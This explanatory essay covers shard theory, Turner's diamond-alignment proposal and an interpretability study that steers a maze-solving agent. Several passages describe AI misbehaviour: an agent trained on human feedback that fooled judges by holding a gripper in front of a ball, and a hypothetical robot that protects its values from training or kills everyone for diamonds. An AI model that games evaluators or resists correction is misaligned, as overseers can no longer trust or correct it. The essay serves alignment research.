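Pope replied that genes probably explain about half of the variation in values, and that shard theory is about how genes influence values. A gene that affects taste can make someone like chocolate without specifying anything about chocolate. Turner makes a similar point about mathematical ability, which seems to be heritable even though evolution is unlikely to have hardwired it.

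Byrnes has a good explanation for the rise with age. People with similar reward circuits tend to end up with similar lives, but this takes time. A sheltered child whose genes make authoritarian ideas appealing can't adopt those ideas before coming across them.

I think these replies answer the argument from heritability, because we can't infer a mechanism from a heritability figure alone, but they also have a drawback.

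 Pope says that the theory probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism, so almost any heritability figure would be compatible with it.

Miller makes another argument that the replies mostly do not rebut. Evolutionary psychologists explain jealousy, kin recognition and cheater detection as adaptations to specific problems. Miller argues that such adaptations can develop reliably because the genome relies on regularities in every child's surroundings. On this view, people could inherit quite specific motives without any circuit that searches the brain for a concept.

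The disagreement is then about how many reward circuits there are and how specialised they are. Byrnes accepts that most of the cortex learns from scratch, but still expects that describing the reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult has learned to want. Turner doesn't consider the first premise essential to the account of how shards form, but would be less confident in that account if the premise turned out to be false.

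### What the theory predicts

One rival to shard theory holds that an agent has a single fixed utility function, which might be reward itself. People know that heroin would activate their reward circuits very strongly, yet most avoid it. Udell argues that they do so because they foresee the drug creating a powerful new shard that would outweigh their present values. In another of Udell's examples, someone turns down a prestigious law school because they fear that life there would strengthen an egotistical streak.

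The heroin case is good evidence that people don't simply maximise reward. It is weaker evidence against a fixed utility function, because an agent that cared only about its children would avoid heroin too. Udell's case of a drinker who alternates between carefully avoiding the bar and bingeing is stronger evidence against one. The drinker seems to act on different values depending on whether alcohol is at hand, which shard theory predicts and a single consistent utility function explains poorly.

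The other rival view treats a trained agent as a loose collection of rules of thumb. Shard theory instead predicts that the learned influences will interlock. They should respond to things out of sight, combine into plans, and sometimes steer the agent away from situations that would activate a competing influence, as when the drinker avoids the bar. Some critics still think this adds little to the usual assumption that neural networks are sets of heuristics. Turner replies that people who make that assumption usually mean shallow statistical rules, whereas shard theory is about how simple rules build up into intelligence.

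Shard theorists also predict that an agent's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences, and that developers could learn to produce the values they want by choosing the right reward schedule. The second claim is more doubtful, because changing the random seed was enough to change which target the maze agents preferred, even though the reward was the same. Some shard theorists add that network architecture matters relatively little. A possible counterexample is that a dog brought up like a child would presumably still have a dog's values, although this isn't a clean test, since dogs have different reward circuits as well as different brains.

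The theory doesn't explain why people become better at learning from their mistakes as they get older, sometimes long after the event and without any new reward or penalty. If the reward circuits have no access to concepts, a better understanding of the past shouldn't change what those circuits strengthen. Udell counts this among the confusions that might falsify the theory.

Shards also differ less from utility functions as agents become more capable. Udell regards shards as the form a utility function takes in an agent too limited to represent a complete one. If the shards coordinated perfectly, the agent would behave roughly as if it were maximising a single blend of them. The theory's distinctive predictions are therefore mostly about agents that plan, but not yet coherently.

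### The missing step from habits to planners

In shard theory, a shard begins as a simple rule such as "if there is juice in front of you, grab it". In Udell's version, large shards eventually have rich world models and negotiate with one another. Critics object that the theory doesn't explain how shards get from one stage to the other. Researchers already expected an advanced AI to begin as a bundle of heuristics and end up as a rational agent, but they didn't know how this would happen. On this objection, shard theory leaves the same question unanswered for the shards inside the agent.

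Turner agrees that there is a substantial gap and worked on pseudocode for how an agent made of shards might plan, but later switched to experiments. Turner cites a maze-solving network as evidence that real systems develop several shards for different situations.

Lawrence Chan, who has written a sympathetic but sceptical review of the theory, describes a mechanism that fills part of the gap. Suppose one shard makes a person want sweets on seeing them, while another plans ahead for the sake of health. The health shard keeps the person away from sweet shops, so the sweets shard rarely becomes active and gains no further strength. If both start at strength 1, the formula used for the baby gives each a 50% chance of prevailing. If the health shard then grows to 3 while the other stays at 1, the sweets shard's chance falls to 12%.

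This explains how a planning shard could gain influence once it exists, but not how a habit becomes a planning shard. It also makes self-control look easier than it is, since people can repeatedly fail to keep to a diet.

A more basic difficulty, as Chan points out, is that nobody has defined a shard precisely or given a procedure for finding one in a network. Two researchers could therefore examine the same network and disagree about how many shards it contains, with no way to determine who is right. The theory does at least require every shard to trace back to rewards the agent actually received, so a shard can't explain just any behaviour.

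### Choices the theory leaves open

Shard theory leaves open many choices that developers would have to make if they used it to give an AI good values. *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters*, a forum post by Charlie Steiner, considers a plan in which developers first train a world model and then use rewards, in a carefully chosen series of situations, to grow shards that care about human values.

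The concepts that those shards attach to will depend on the training situations. If the situations are all simple, the agent can do well with heuristics that don't refer to people. If they become complex too quickly, training may fail, or the agent may settle for heuristics that are merely better than nothing. Steiner compares this to learning chess by playing only against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, with a reward for each captured piece. The learner would find short-term ways to win pieces but wouldn't learn to win games. Steiner adds that developers would need to control when the agent starts to reflect on its own values, since it might otherwise preserve goals that they didn't intend.

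Turner, who had discussed many of these questions in an earlier proposal for an AI that values diamonds, replied that value formation may be robust enough for fairly obvious choices to work. Steiner asked how anyone could find that out beforehand, and Turner answered that it might be true without anyone knowing it. That is correct, but it's little help to a developer who has to pick a training schedule. Steiner also pointed out that a process is robust only to some range of changes, and that developers who think about the problem in the wrong terms may make changes outside that range.

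Both, however, have suggested using moderately complex environments, such as Atari games, to study which training schedules lead to which kinds of generalisation.

### People and artificial agents

Shard theory could be right about artificial networks even if it is wrong about people. Networks usually start with far less built-in structure than a brain, so specialised motives that humans inherit, such as jealousy, if they exist, would not be an objection to the theory's account of how networks acquire goals. Chan makes this point but adds that failure in the human case would seriously damage the theory's credibility. Pope has tentatively guessed that human learning within a lifetime provides about 60% of the available evidence on how an agent's goals relate to its training signal.

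Even if shard theory explains people well, it may not explain machines. A baby's reward circuits may be unable to recognise a friend, but developers often score a language model's answers with a second trained network, which can have its own concepts. They can also pause training, examine what the model has learned and change the reward. The genome can do neither, so developers don't necessarily share its limits.

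The premise about prediction fits pretrained language models better than it fits small maze agents. Language models are still an imperfect match for babies, who learn from prediction and reward at the same time.

Chan doubts that agents will keep pursuing stand-ins for reward as they train on more kinds of task. In Chan's view, fewer stand-ins will then match reward in every task, so training will increasingly favour agents that represent reward directly and pursue it. A contributor to the forum discussion *what should we think about shard theory in light of chain of* takes a similar view. They think that shard theory describes animals and current language models fairly well, but that a more intelligent system might form an accurate concept of reward and aim for it, or might reflect on its shards until it effectively had a single goal. Neither supports the forecast with an experiment.

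## Whether a concept must exist before a goal can use it

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner applies shard theory to a hypothetical project to train a robot to want diamonds. Diamonds are a convenient target because using them avoids having to settle what humans ought to value. Turner only wants to show that a developer could make an advanced AI care about a chosen thing rather than a stand-in for it. The AI in his story ends up killing everyone to secure its diamond supply, but that doesn't matter for this purpose.

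The AI has to make many diamonds but doesn't have to make as many as possible, because Turner thinks an agent that maximises a single quantity would be extremely hard to produce. Turner made up many of the story's details, expects a lot of them to be wrong, and considers language models a more likely route to advanced AI than the one in the story. The story is most useful for testing one inference about how reward selects among concepts.

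### Training a robot to want diamonds

The developers first pretrain a large network on several kinds of data, in which diamonds appear more often than usual. Turner expects the network to form a concept of diamond. That expectation relies partly on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different learning systems arrive at the same high-level concepts because those concepts summarise the world well.

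Next, the network learns to control a robot by imitating recordings of people, some of whom walk up to diamonds because they want them. A network that represents the diamond can more easily predict where these people will go, so Turner has another reason to expect the network to learn the concept. Imitation also makes the robot sometimes approach diamonds, which it must do before reward can strengthen that behaviour.

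Reward comes last. A policy gradient method rewards the robot for approaching a diamond and penalises it for approaching other things. Turner lists six situations:

- a diamond (approaching earns a reward)
- a sapphire (approaching earns a penalty)
- nothing at all (no reward or penalty)
- five chairs (penalty)
- a white shiny object that isn't a diamond (penalty)
- a small object that isn't a diamond (penalty)

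The tasks then get harder. The robot wins chess games and solves mazes, always with a diamond and a reward at the end, while it continues to learn by prediction.

Turner infers that in the early trials, a network that already represents diamonds needs only a small change to follow the rule "if there is a diamond, move towards it". Turner expects few other active concepts to separate the rewarded approaches from the penalised ones. Reward should therefore strengthen the influence of whichever available concept best predicts the rewarded action, and the developer picks the situations so that the diamond concept is the best predictor.

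If this works, nobody has to define how pure a diamond must be or which arrangements of atoms count as diamond. The more strongly the robot's own diamond concept responds to an object, the more readily the robot approaches it, so it heads for typical diamonds.

### What an update does to the available features

A small extension of the two-number policy shows when the inference holds. Let the preference for approaching an object be a sum in which each feature's activation is multiplied by a weight, and fix the preference for staying put at 0. All the weights start at 0, so the robot approaches half the time. After each approach, every weight changes by

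step size × reward × (1 − probability of approaching) × that feature's activation

Suppose the step size is 1 and the network has two features. One has an activation of 1 for anything shiny, and the other only for diamonds. The robot approaches a diamond and gets a reward of 1, then approaches a sapphire and gets −1, and training applies both changes together. The diamond adds 0.5 to both weights. The sapphire subtracts 0.5 from the shiny weight, which returns it to 0. The robot now approaches diamonds 62% of the time and sapphires 50% of the time, as Turner would hope.

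Without the diamond feature, the effects of the two trials cancel out. The robot treats diamonds and sapphires alike, and it will not learn to tell them apart however many more trials it goes through.

If the network instead has a feature for blue things, the first update puts the blue weight at −0.5, so the robot approaches sapphires only 38% of the time. With more training, it will learn to reliably separate the two stones as shiny things that are blue and shiny things that aren't, and will then walk up to rubies.

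A network doesn't need a concept of diamond to behave correctly in training, since a combination of cruder features may be enough. But those features determine what it will later treat as a diamond. The same was true of the maze agents that detected a yellow line through one colour channel.

The example holds the features fixed, but a real update also adjusts the weights that produce them, so reward might strengthen a faint response to diamonds or create a new feature. The extent to which reward training does this is an empirical question, and some of the evidence comes from language models.

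Turner also cares about how active a feature is because, under the formula, a diamond feature with an activation of 2 would gain twice as much from each reward as one with an activation of 1. Turner therefore likes Charles Foster's suggestion to put a label saying "diamond" beneath the stone, on the assumption that reward training favours salient features, which experiments on training order have examined. The label could backfire, though, because it would also activate any feature the network has for written words. Turner's safer suggestion is to look at which features a diamond activates inside the network, then change the situations until only the diamond feature separates reward from penalty.

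### Will the first concept last?

Turner wants these trials to happen early, before the robot knows anything about its training. A robot that liked all shiny objects and understood its training could avoid sapphires just to stop the training from changing its values. A robot that doesn't understand its training can't do this, so the penalties act on its real tendencies.

The diamond concept must then persist while the network learns more advanced concepts. Turner argues that it will, because once a concept reliably leads to reward, further rewards do little to strengthen competing concepts. In the example, once the robot approaches diamonds 99% of the time, each further reward changes the weights by only 0.01 times the activation, so a newly learned feature that also detects diamonds would gain influence very slowly.

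One commenter on the essay doubts that early learning has such lasting effects, arguing that each update strengthens every input that would have helped, which should spread influence over many features rather than build up one that already works. The commenter also expects order to matter less in larger networks, because each weight moves less during training, but adds that developers usually train larger networks on more data, which might make order matter again. Turner replies that learning algorithms may simply have this convenient property, especially if people have it, and agrees with another reader that the diamond concept might not be protected in this way.

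Turner has some evidence that developers could study the early stages of training in advance. A study of image classifiers found that networks with different architectures learn the examples in real datasets in a similar order. If that extends to reward training, experiments on small agents could show which concepts reward attaches to first. But the pattern disappeared on artificial datasets built for the study, which examined how networks learn to classify images rather than how agents acquire goals.

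### Glitter, proximity and finishing the task

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, expects the robot to acquire many goals close to the intended one. It might want glittering things or stones cut in a particular style, or it might want to be near diamonds rather than want diamonds to exist.

Turner asks why the robot would acquire these goals instead of a diamond goal, rather than alongside one. The plan needs a strong diamond shard but allows other shards too. Turner still considers stand-ins one of the main ways the plan could fail, but expects fairly simple changes in training to deal with them.

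That is plausible for glitter, because the trials with the sapphire and the white shiny object penalise it directly. Proximity is harder because the robot is rewarded for being near a diamond, so "be near diamonds" and "let there be diamonds" fit every trial equally well. The alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out in the comments that nothing in the proposed training rewards the robot for making diamonds. It might never think of making them, or might come to dislike the existence of distant ones. Wentworth would instead reward it for increasing the total amount of diamond.

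Turner includes a stage that trains the robot to want more diamonds. The robot chooses between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, and training penalises the first choice and rewards the second. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so the reward favours the larger expected number. Wentworth replied that the effect would depend on how the robot is "given" the diamonds. Turner agreed that developers could add a reward for making diamonds but thought the robot would probably learn to want to make them anyway. He compared this to his own wish to see Dyson swarms, vast arrays of solar collectors around a star, although he has never been rewarded for building one. The comparison is weak evidence, since Turner has read about Dyson swarms and has many other values that could make them appealing.

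Soares also argues that a robot trained only around diamonds won't become very intelligent. If developers add tasks that require thought, the rewards will strengthen goals that help with thinking, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replies that the chess games and mazes were meant to require thought, and that it would be fine for the robot to value understanding as well.

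To explain how the robot could surpass the people it imitates, Turner points to simple formulas that predict outcomes better than human experts do. Experts are often good at noticing what matters but bad at deciding how much weight to give it. Similarly, the robot might learn from reward to combine the skills it copied from people more effectively than they do, although Turner accepts that this would take a lot of training.

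Turner expects diamonds to remain the strongest goal because a diamond is present at every reward, whereas chess is present at only some. But finishing a task also precedes every reward in the later stages, so the same reasoning supports a goal of finishing tasks. The early trials favour diamonds over finishing tasks only if the influence of those trials lasts.

Even a robot that did want diamonds might stop wanting them once it reflected on its values. Soares notes that many people couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one at a time but could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people, or less about people nearby. Turner answers that an agent choosing plans by how many diamonds they produce would reject a plan to stop caring about diamonds. This seems right if the diamond shard is in control when reflection begins. One commenter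 suspects that the shards most involved in planning, such as one for seeking power, would have more influence at that point and would treat the others much as a person treats an urge to eat ice cream.

### When the labels are wrong

Wentworth's main objection is that people make mistakes when they hand out rewards. If the robot sometimes gets a reward for approaching cut glass, "approach diamonds" fails to predict that reward, but "approach whatever the labeller will reward" predicts it. Once the robot has a concept of the labelling process, Wentworth expects reward to strengthen that concept more than its concept of diamonds.

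Pope doubts that learners find such hidden causes easily. People learn that they have reward circuits from neuroscience, not from the pattern of their own rewards, and even neuroscientists don't usually make activating those circuits their goal. People who guess at a hidden cause often guess wrongly, as when they blame a natural disaster on an angry god. Pope also notes that networks readily memorise exceptions to a simple rule instead of finding a more complicated rule that explains them.

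Wentworth partly accepted this but replied that the robot only has to learn a simple pattern in the labeller's mistakes, without understanding the labeller. In one experiment, an AI trained with human feedback learned to hold a gripper in front of a ball so that the gripper appeared to be grasping it. The AI could learn this without any idea of who was judging it or why they were fooled.

Pope thinks the robot would end up with many overlapping shards, each based on a slightly different idea of a diamond. It might value both rough slabs and cut and polished stones but prefer the latter, because the labellers did. Wentworth is not much reassured by this variety, since whatever makes one shard's stand-in for a diamond fail will probably make others fail too, and a group of similar shards could control most decisions.

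The dispute is also about timing. Turner argues that the robot has a diamond concept when reward begins but has never seen this particular labelling process, so the first updates can only use the diamond concept. Another commenter agrees that the order could matter. If the robot first comes to want diamonds and wants to keep wanting them, it might later discover the labellers' mistakes and choose not to exploit them, because doing so would change its values. Wentworth thinks the robot would learn to control its own training in this way too late, because that is much harder than noticing the mistakes. Turner expects the robot to understand its own values fairly early, because it needs to predict its own actions, and says it could also protect those values simply by continuing to pursue diamonds.

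Turner's argument is weaker for a network that has already read about reward and labelling, as a language model probably has.

### Goal length in the agent's own concepts

Wentworth suggests comparing goals by how short each one is when written in the concepts the agent already has. Wentworth considers this a better test than whether the robot has a concept of diamond or of the labeller, because a goal usually combines several concepts. Even "approach diamonds" requires a concept of approaching, and so some representation of the robot's own body. A short goal should be easier to learn because fewer parts of the network have to change together.

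The table uses three candidate goals to show how this could work. A goal's length is the number of concepts it uses. The second column lists the concepts we assume pretraining has supplied, and the next columns give the goals' lengths with those concepts, after removing "diamond", and after adding "jewel", a single concept for a clear, cut stone.

| Candidate goal | Concepts | Original length | Without "diamond" | With "jewel" |
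|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach diamonds | approach, diamond | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Approach what the labeller rewards | approach, labeller, reward | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Approach clear cut stones | approach, clear, cut, stone | 4 | 4 | 2 |

When the network has the concept "diamond", the intended goal is the shortest of the three. Without that concept, the network has to express the goal using other concepts, perhaps as "approach hard clear stones of carbon", which makes it the longest. A developer could use the same rewards in both cases and get different goals.

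Adding a concept can do as much damage as removing one. If a network also has the concept "jewel", it can represent the goal of approaching clear, cut stones as easily as the goal of approaching diamonds. If the labellers mistake cut glass for diamonds, the goal of approaching clear, cut stones also fits the labels better, so a network that has the concept of a diamond could still learn the wrong goal.

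A longer goal can predict rewards more accurately than a shorter one, and Wentworth and Turner disagree about how to weigh length against accuracy. Wentworth typically expects a shard's weight to grow exponentially with the amount it predicts correctly. Suppose each additional concept makes a goal start out 1,000 times weaker, and each mistaken reward that one goal predicts and its rival doesn't doubles the ratio of their strengths. Ten mistakes then make up for one additional concept, because 2^10 is 1,024. If the labellers make 20 mistakes in 1,000 trials, the goal of approaching what they reward ends up about 1,000 times stronger than the diamond goal, even though it uses one more concept.

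Turner guessed that mistakes weaken the intended goal roughly in proportion to how common they are. Twenty mistakes in 1,000 would then weaken it by about 2%, which the diamond goal's shorter length could easily outweigh. Turner had imagined between 50 and 1,000 labelled trials, so the two views lead to very different predictions for the same experiment. Wentworth later said that exponential growth wasn't obvious or essential to the argument, since long training on varied data might also favour the goal that fits the labels best.

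Nobody in the exchange offers a way to measure these lengths in a real network. A length depends on what counts as one concept, and a concept the network uses often should presumably add less to it than one it rarely uses. The idea still improves on asking only whether a concept exists, because it explains why a network with a well-developed concept of diamonds might not learn to pursue them.

### Choosing a goal from what the agent has learned

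Reward may attach to the wrong concept, so a developer could try to find the right one and connect it directly to the agent's decisions. Seth Herd groups several proposals of this kind under the name "goals selected from learned knowledge". The agent first learns about the world by any effective method. The developers then pause its training and choose a goal from the concepts it has formed.

Herd compares the problem to teaching an alien what kindness means without a shared language. A teacher could show the alien many examples of people helping each other, but it might conclude that the teacher meant charity. If the teacher could read its mind, they could wait until it thought of kindness and signal "that!" Herd also argues that prediction produces better concepts than reward does, because it provides detailed information about what happened instead of a single number.

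Byrnes proposed one version in 2023, for AI systems that learn in roughly the way Byrnes thinks the brain does. According to Herd's summary in *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, developers evoke a set of representations in the part of the system that learns about the world. They then set the weights that connect those representations to the critic, which estimates how good things are.

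Byrnes illustrates this with a person who suddenly comes to love the moon. In his simplified model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts. If the person gives the moon a value of 0 and posters a value of 1, with equal weights, the thought of a moon poster is worth 0.5. Raising the moon's value to 10 raises the poster's value to 5.5, although nobody has ever rewarded the person for buying one. The new goal affects how the person values everything they associate with the moon, so the quality of their concept of the moon matters a great deal.

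Byrnes's example for an AI is "human flourishing". To find the concept, developers could play the system videos and record which units are active when someone says those words. But they might instead find the concept of a person saying "human flourishing". This is the labelling problem again, because the examples fit both concepts. Unlike a reward process, however, developers can test a candidate concept in other situations and study what it connects to before they use it.

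Byrnes thinks a goal's target has to be a single unit in the system's world model, which rules out goals that take a long chain of thought to express. Concepts about the outside world are also easier to find. Developers can show a system examples of flourishing, but to find its concept of "I am being helpful" they would have to observe it while it is sincerely helpful, and a system that was only pretending might look the same.

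Byrnes acknowledges that developers must make the change after the system has learned the concept but before it is able and willing to resist. The concept may also split as the system learns more, and Byrnes has no way to control which part the system would continue to value. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes still lists the approach as one of "two sketchy plans" for alignment.

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes that developers find an AI's general search process and set its target to the concept they want. This assumes that the AI has such a process, one that can look for ways to achieve any goal. Wentworth expects setting the target to be more like writing it in the AI's own language of concepts than like looking up a concept, and guesses that "user intention" would be easier to write than "human values". Developers would probably have to repeat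 the step throughout training. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slight error in the target could then be disastrous.

Rohin Shah doubts that such a search process will exist in the systems that matter. Considering every possible plan takes too much computation, so a capable system will rely on shortcuts for finding good plans, and those shortcuts may work for only one goal. Another commenter points out that Stockfish's tables of endgame positions would be useless if someone retargeted the engine to have as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to a target helps with the search whatever the target is. People can also switch between very different tasks at work, which suggests that at least some of their planning is general.

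For an AI agent built around a language model, Herd suggests stating the goal in words. This makes a complicated goal easy to express, but the agent's understanding of the words may still differ from the developer's, or change in new situations. Herd therefore favours a more modest goal, such as doing what people mean and checking with them, which would let them correct a bad choice.

One reader responded that reinforcement learning may already select goals from learned knowledge, which is close to what Turner's diamond story assumes. In practice, it differs from choosing a concept by hand when the network lacks that concept. A developer who searches the network for "diamond" will find nothing to connect to the goal, or will settle for "jewel". Reward would at least push the network towards a better concept, but only until some combination of existing features earned just as much reward.

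## Finding the features that steer a maze-solving agent

A developer who wants to connect a chosen concept to an agent's decisions first has to find that concept in the network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. They found activations that track the cheese's location in the maze, and they could often send the agent somewhere else by changing just one of them. Turner supervised the project, partly to find out whether a real network contains anything like shards.

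The network has 3.5 million adjustable values. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. It has no memory, so each move depends only on the current picture. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, and only one direct route connects any two squares. During training the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 block of squares in the top-right corner, and the agent learned to reach it nearly every time. Mini and colleagues studied what the agent did when the cheese was elsewhere.

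### Cheese or corner

In the new mazes, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead. Occasionally it reaches neither and stops in a dead end some way below the corner. Mini and colleagues use the term "decision square" for the place where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and discarded those that had no decision square or had cheese in the training corner. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

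They then tried to predict the outcome from the layout, using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into the probability of a yes-or-no result. Three measurements were enough to predict 82.4% of outcomes in mazes held back for testing, whereas always guessing "cheese" gets 71.4%:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
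- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The larger any of these is, the less likely the agent is to go for the cheese. Distance from the corner matters most. Accuracy falls to 75.9% without it, but stays above 81% if either of the others is left out. Turner, Mini, Grietzer and others first reported the work in a March 2023 forum post with almost the same title, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, which describes two mazes that show the effect. The agent makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze, but won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner in the other.

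The last measurement on the list, straight-line distance to the cheese, is surprising. An agent that wanted to reach the cheese quickly would count steps and ignore straight-line distance, because it can't walk through walls. But the evidence for this effect is also the weakest. Step distance and straight-line distance from the decision square are strongly correlated (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate. In a second batch of mazes, some regressions did no better with the straight-line distance than without it. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, and the effect vanished in three and reversed in one.

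Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it follows. The regression alone doesn't establish this. An agent with one fixed set of values would also skip cheese that was many steps away or far from the corner, if it valued each step spent near the corner a little, valued cheese a lot, and discounted later gains. Only the straight-line effect would be hard to explain this way, so the regression's support for several goals depends on the least certain finding.

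Turner also argues that this agent doesn't fit the usual account of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns one of several goals that would all have earned full reward in training. "Go to the corner" isn't such a goal, because the cheese could be on any open square in the block, and an agent that only went to the corner would often miss it. "Get the cheese" would have earned full reward, but the agent doesn't reliably do that either. Turner infers that training produced a mixture of influences that worked well together in the training mazes. One reader doubted that anyone believes training simply picks out reward-maximising goals, since on that view networks would just memorise their training data. The example still counts against describing this agent as having a single misgeneralised goal.

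### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The network is convolutional, which means it applies the same small filters at every position in the picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, or activations, called a channel. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each 16 by 16, for 32,768 activations in all. The grids keep the layout of the picture, so a researcher can tell which part of the maze each activation corresponds to.

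Peli Grietzer looked through these channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive patch moved with it. Setting the whole channel to zero made the agent slightly but reliably less drawn to cheese, with no other visible effect. The team identified ten more cheese-tracking channels by eye.

The channels track the cheese's location even in parts of the maze where cheese never appeared in training. This is mostly because the network is convolutional, so a filter that responds to cheese in one corner will respond to it in the others. The agent's behaviour didn't generalize nearly as well, so the network can detect cheese in places where cheese has little effect on what the agent does. The network had no pretraining, so a usable cheese feature can evidently arise during reward training.

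It is less clear whether the feature is a concept of cheese. Mini and colleagues varied the cheese's position but not its appearance, so a detector for one colour could have passed the same tests. The agents that chased yellow are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

### Copying activations from another maze

A channel that responds to cheese might also carry information about walls. To check, Mini and colleagues used resampling, which they adapted from a method called causal scrubbing:

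1. Run the network on maze A and note the most probable action at the decision square.
2. Run it on maze B and save the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Run it on maze A again, but overwrite those channels with the values from B and let the rest of the network finish its calculation.

If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the walls of maze B shouldn't matter. The agent should behave as before when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and otherwise act as if the cheese in A had moved to its location in B. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place.

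The agent often ignores cheese, and moving cheese that it ignores changes nothing, so the 40% isn't a sign of weakness. But the 11% should be zero if the channels carry only the cheese's location, so they must carry something else as well.

A second measurement gave less clear-cut results. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes, and compared the eleven channels with eleven others chosen at random. The forum post also gives figures for two single channels.

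| Channels overwritten | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 alone | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 alone, for comparison | 0.06% | 0.06% |

Overwriting the cheese-tracking channels disturbed the agent only about 30% less when the cheese stayed in place than when it moved. Turner had expected a bigger difference. Averaging over squares may hide part of it, because the agent has no real choice on most squares and the few where the cheese matters count for little. Reassuringly, overwriting random channels caused no more disturbance when the cheese moved than when it stayed in place.

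Unlike a probe, resampling also shows that later parts of the network use what the channels carry.

### Changing one activation

Resampling uses activations from real mazes, but Mini and colleagues next set one by hand. They chose a spot in the maze, set the corresponding activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. When they made this edit at every step, the agent often walked to the chosen spot and ignored the real cheese. They had tuned the size of the edit on a single maze, but it also worked in others.

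The agent is easy to redirect to places near its usual route to the top-right corner and harder to redirect to places far from it. In the forum discussion, the team roughly estimated that in the largest mazes, editing one activation in each of the eleven channels succeeds 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right.

For a more careful measurement, the researchers removed the cheese and scored each target square by the probabilities of the moves on the direct route to it:

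score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of moves on the route and each p is the probability the policy gives to the correct move. If a route takes two moves, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √0.36, or 0.6. Taking the root lets us compare long routes with short ones.

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels raised this to 0.695. At these scores, the agent would complete a ten-move route without a mistake only about 1% and 3% of the time, respectively, though it can take a wrong turn and come back.

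Putting real cheese on the target square steered the agent there more effectively than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find. If someone tries to control an agent by editing a goal feature, any copies they miss will continue to affect its behaviour.

The known channels don't all have the same effect. Editing channel 88 does much the same thing as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 has an effect only in certain parts of the maze. Turner calls the circuits that these channels feed "subshards", small parts of a larger cheese shard.

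### Adding and subtracting whole patterns

A steering vector changes all the activations at one layer together. Mini and colleagues made their first one from two pictures of the same maze, with the agent on its starting square in both:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They then ran the agent through the maze and changed its activations at every step:

new activations = current activations + α × cheese vector

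Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector. Suppose a layer has two activations, which are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it. The cheese vector is then (1, 1), and subtracting it from activations of (2, 5) at a later square gives (1, 4).

On the starting square, the subtraction exactly reproduces the activations of a maze without cheese, so success there would be trivial. Once the agent moves, the activations change, and the difference from the starting square might no longer work. In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting it still greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Using random numbers of similar size instead made the agent's movements incoherent, so the effect doesn't come from disruption alone.

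Adding the cheese vector did nothing. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector stops the agent from detecting cheese at one location, while adding it only signals the presence of cheese that the network has already detected. This would also explain why a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position. In many mazes, subtracting the vector made the agent behave just as it would if there were no cheese, but in a few it didn't.

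Turner based the other vector on Grietzer's observation that the agent was more drawn to the top right when it could get closer to the extreme corner of the picture. He opened a path to that corner and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the resulting top-right vector drew the agent to the corner, including in mazes where it had previously stopped in a dead end. Subtracting the vector did not make the agent any less likely to go there, and Turner could not explain why. Very large multiples of the vector ruined the agent's behaviour.

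The two vectors also work together. When the researchers added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector, the agent ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. The researchers had not expected this, because training had not exposed the network to such changes.

Before finding these two vectors, Turner had looked for others of this kind and failed. But the cheese vector result is not limited to one network. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze agents with cheese regions of different sizes, and subtracting a cheese vector worked on all those that ever went out of their way for cheese, although the result for one was ambiguous. In the network trained with a 6-by-6 region, *adding* the vector increased cheese-seeking in the one maze that Turner describes. This is a problem for Grietzer's explanation, unless this network detects cheese less strongly to begin with.

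### Does channel 55 hold a belief or a motivation?

Editing channel 55 might change the agent's internal estimate of where the cheese is, or it might change what the agent is trying to reach. An observer can't tell which from the agent's movements alone. Similarly, a room gets colder whether someone holds a candle to the thermostat's sensor or turns down the dial, and the room's temperature doesn't show which happened.

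A reader of the forum post suggested to the team that channel 55 was at least as likely to represent the agent's belief about where the cheese is as its motivation to seek it. When the cheese moves, the agent's record of its location should change, and channel 55 does change this way. The team replied that the channels seem to start different computations, each of which encourages the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. They added that any motivation must consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation on their own. On this view, "cheese-seeking motivation" is just the part of the network that draws the agent to a place and follows the cheese when there is any, and channel 55 belongs to that part.

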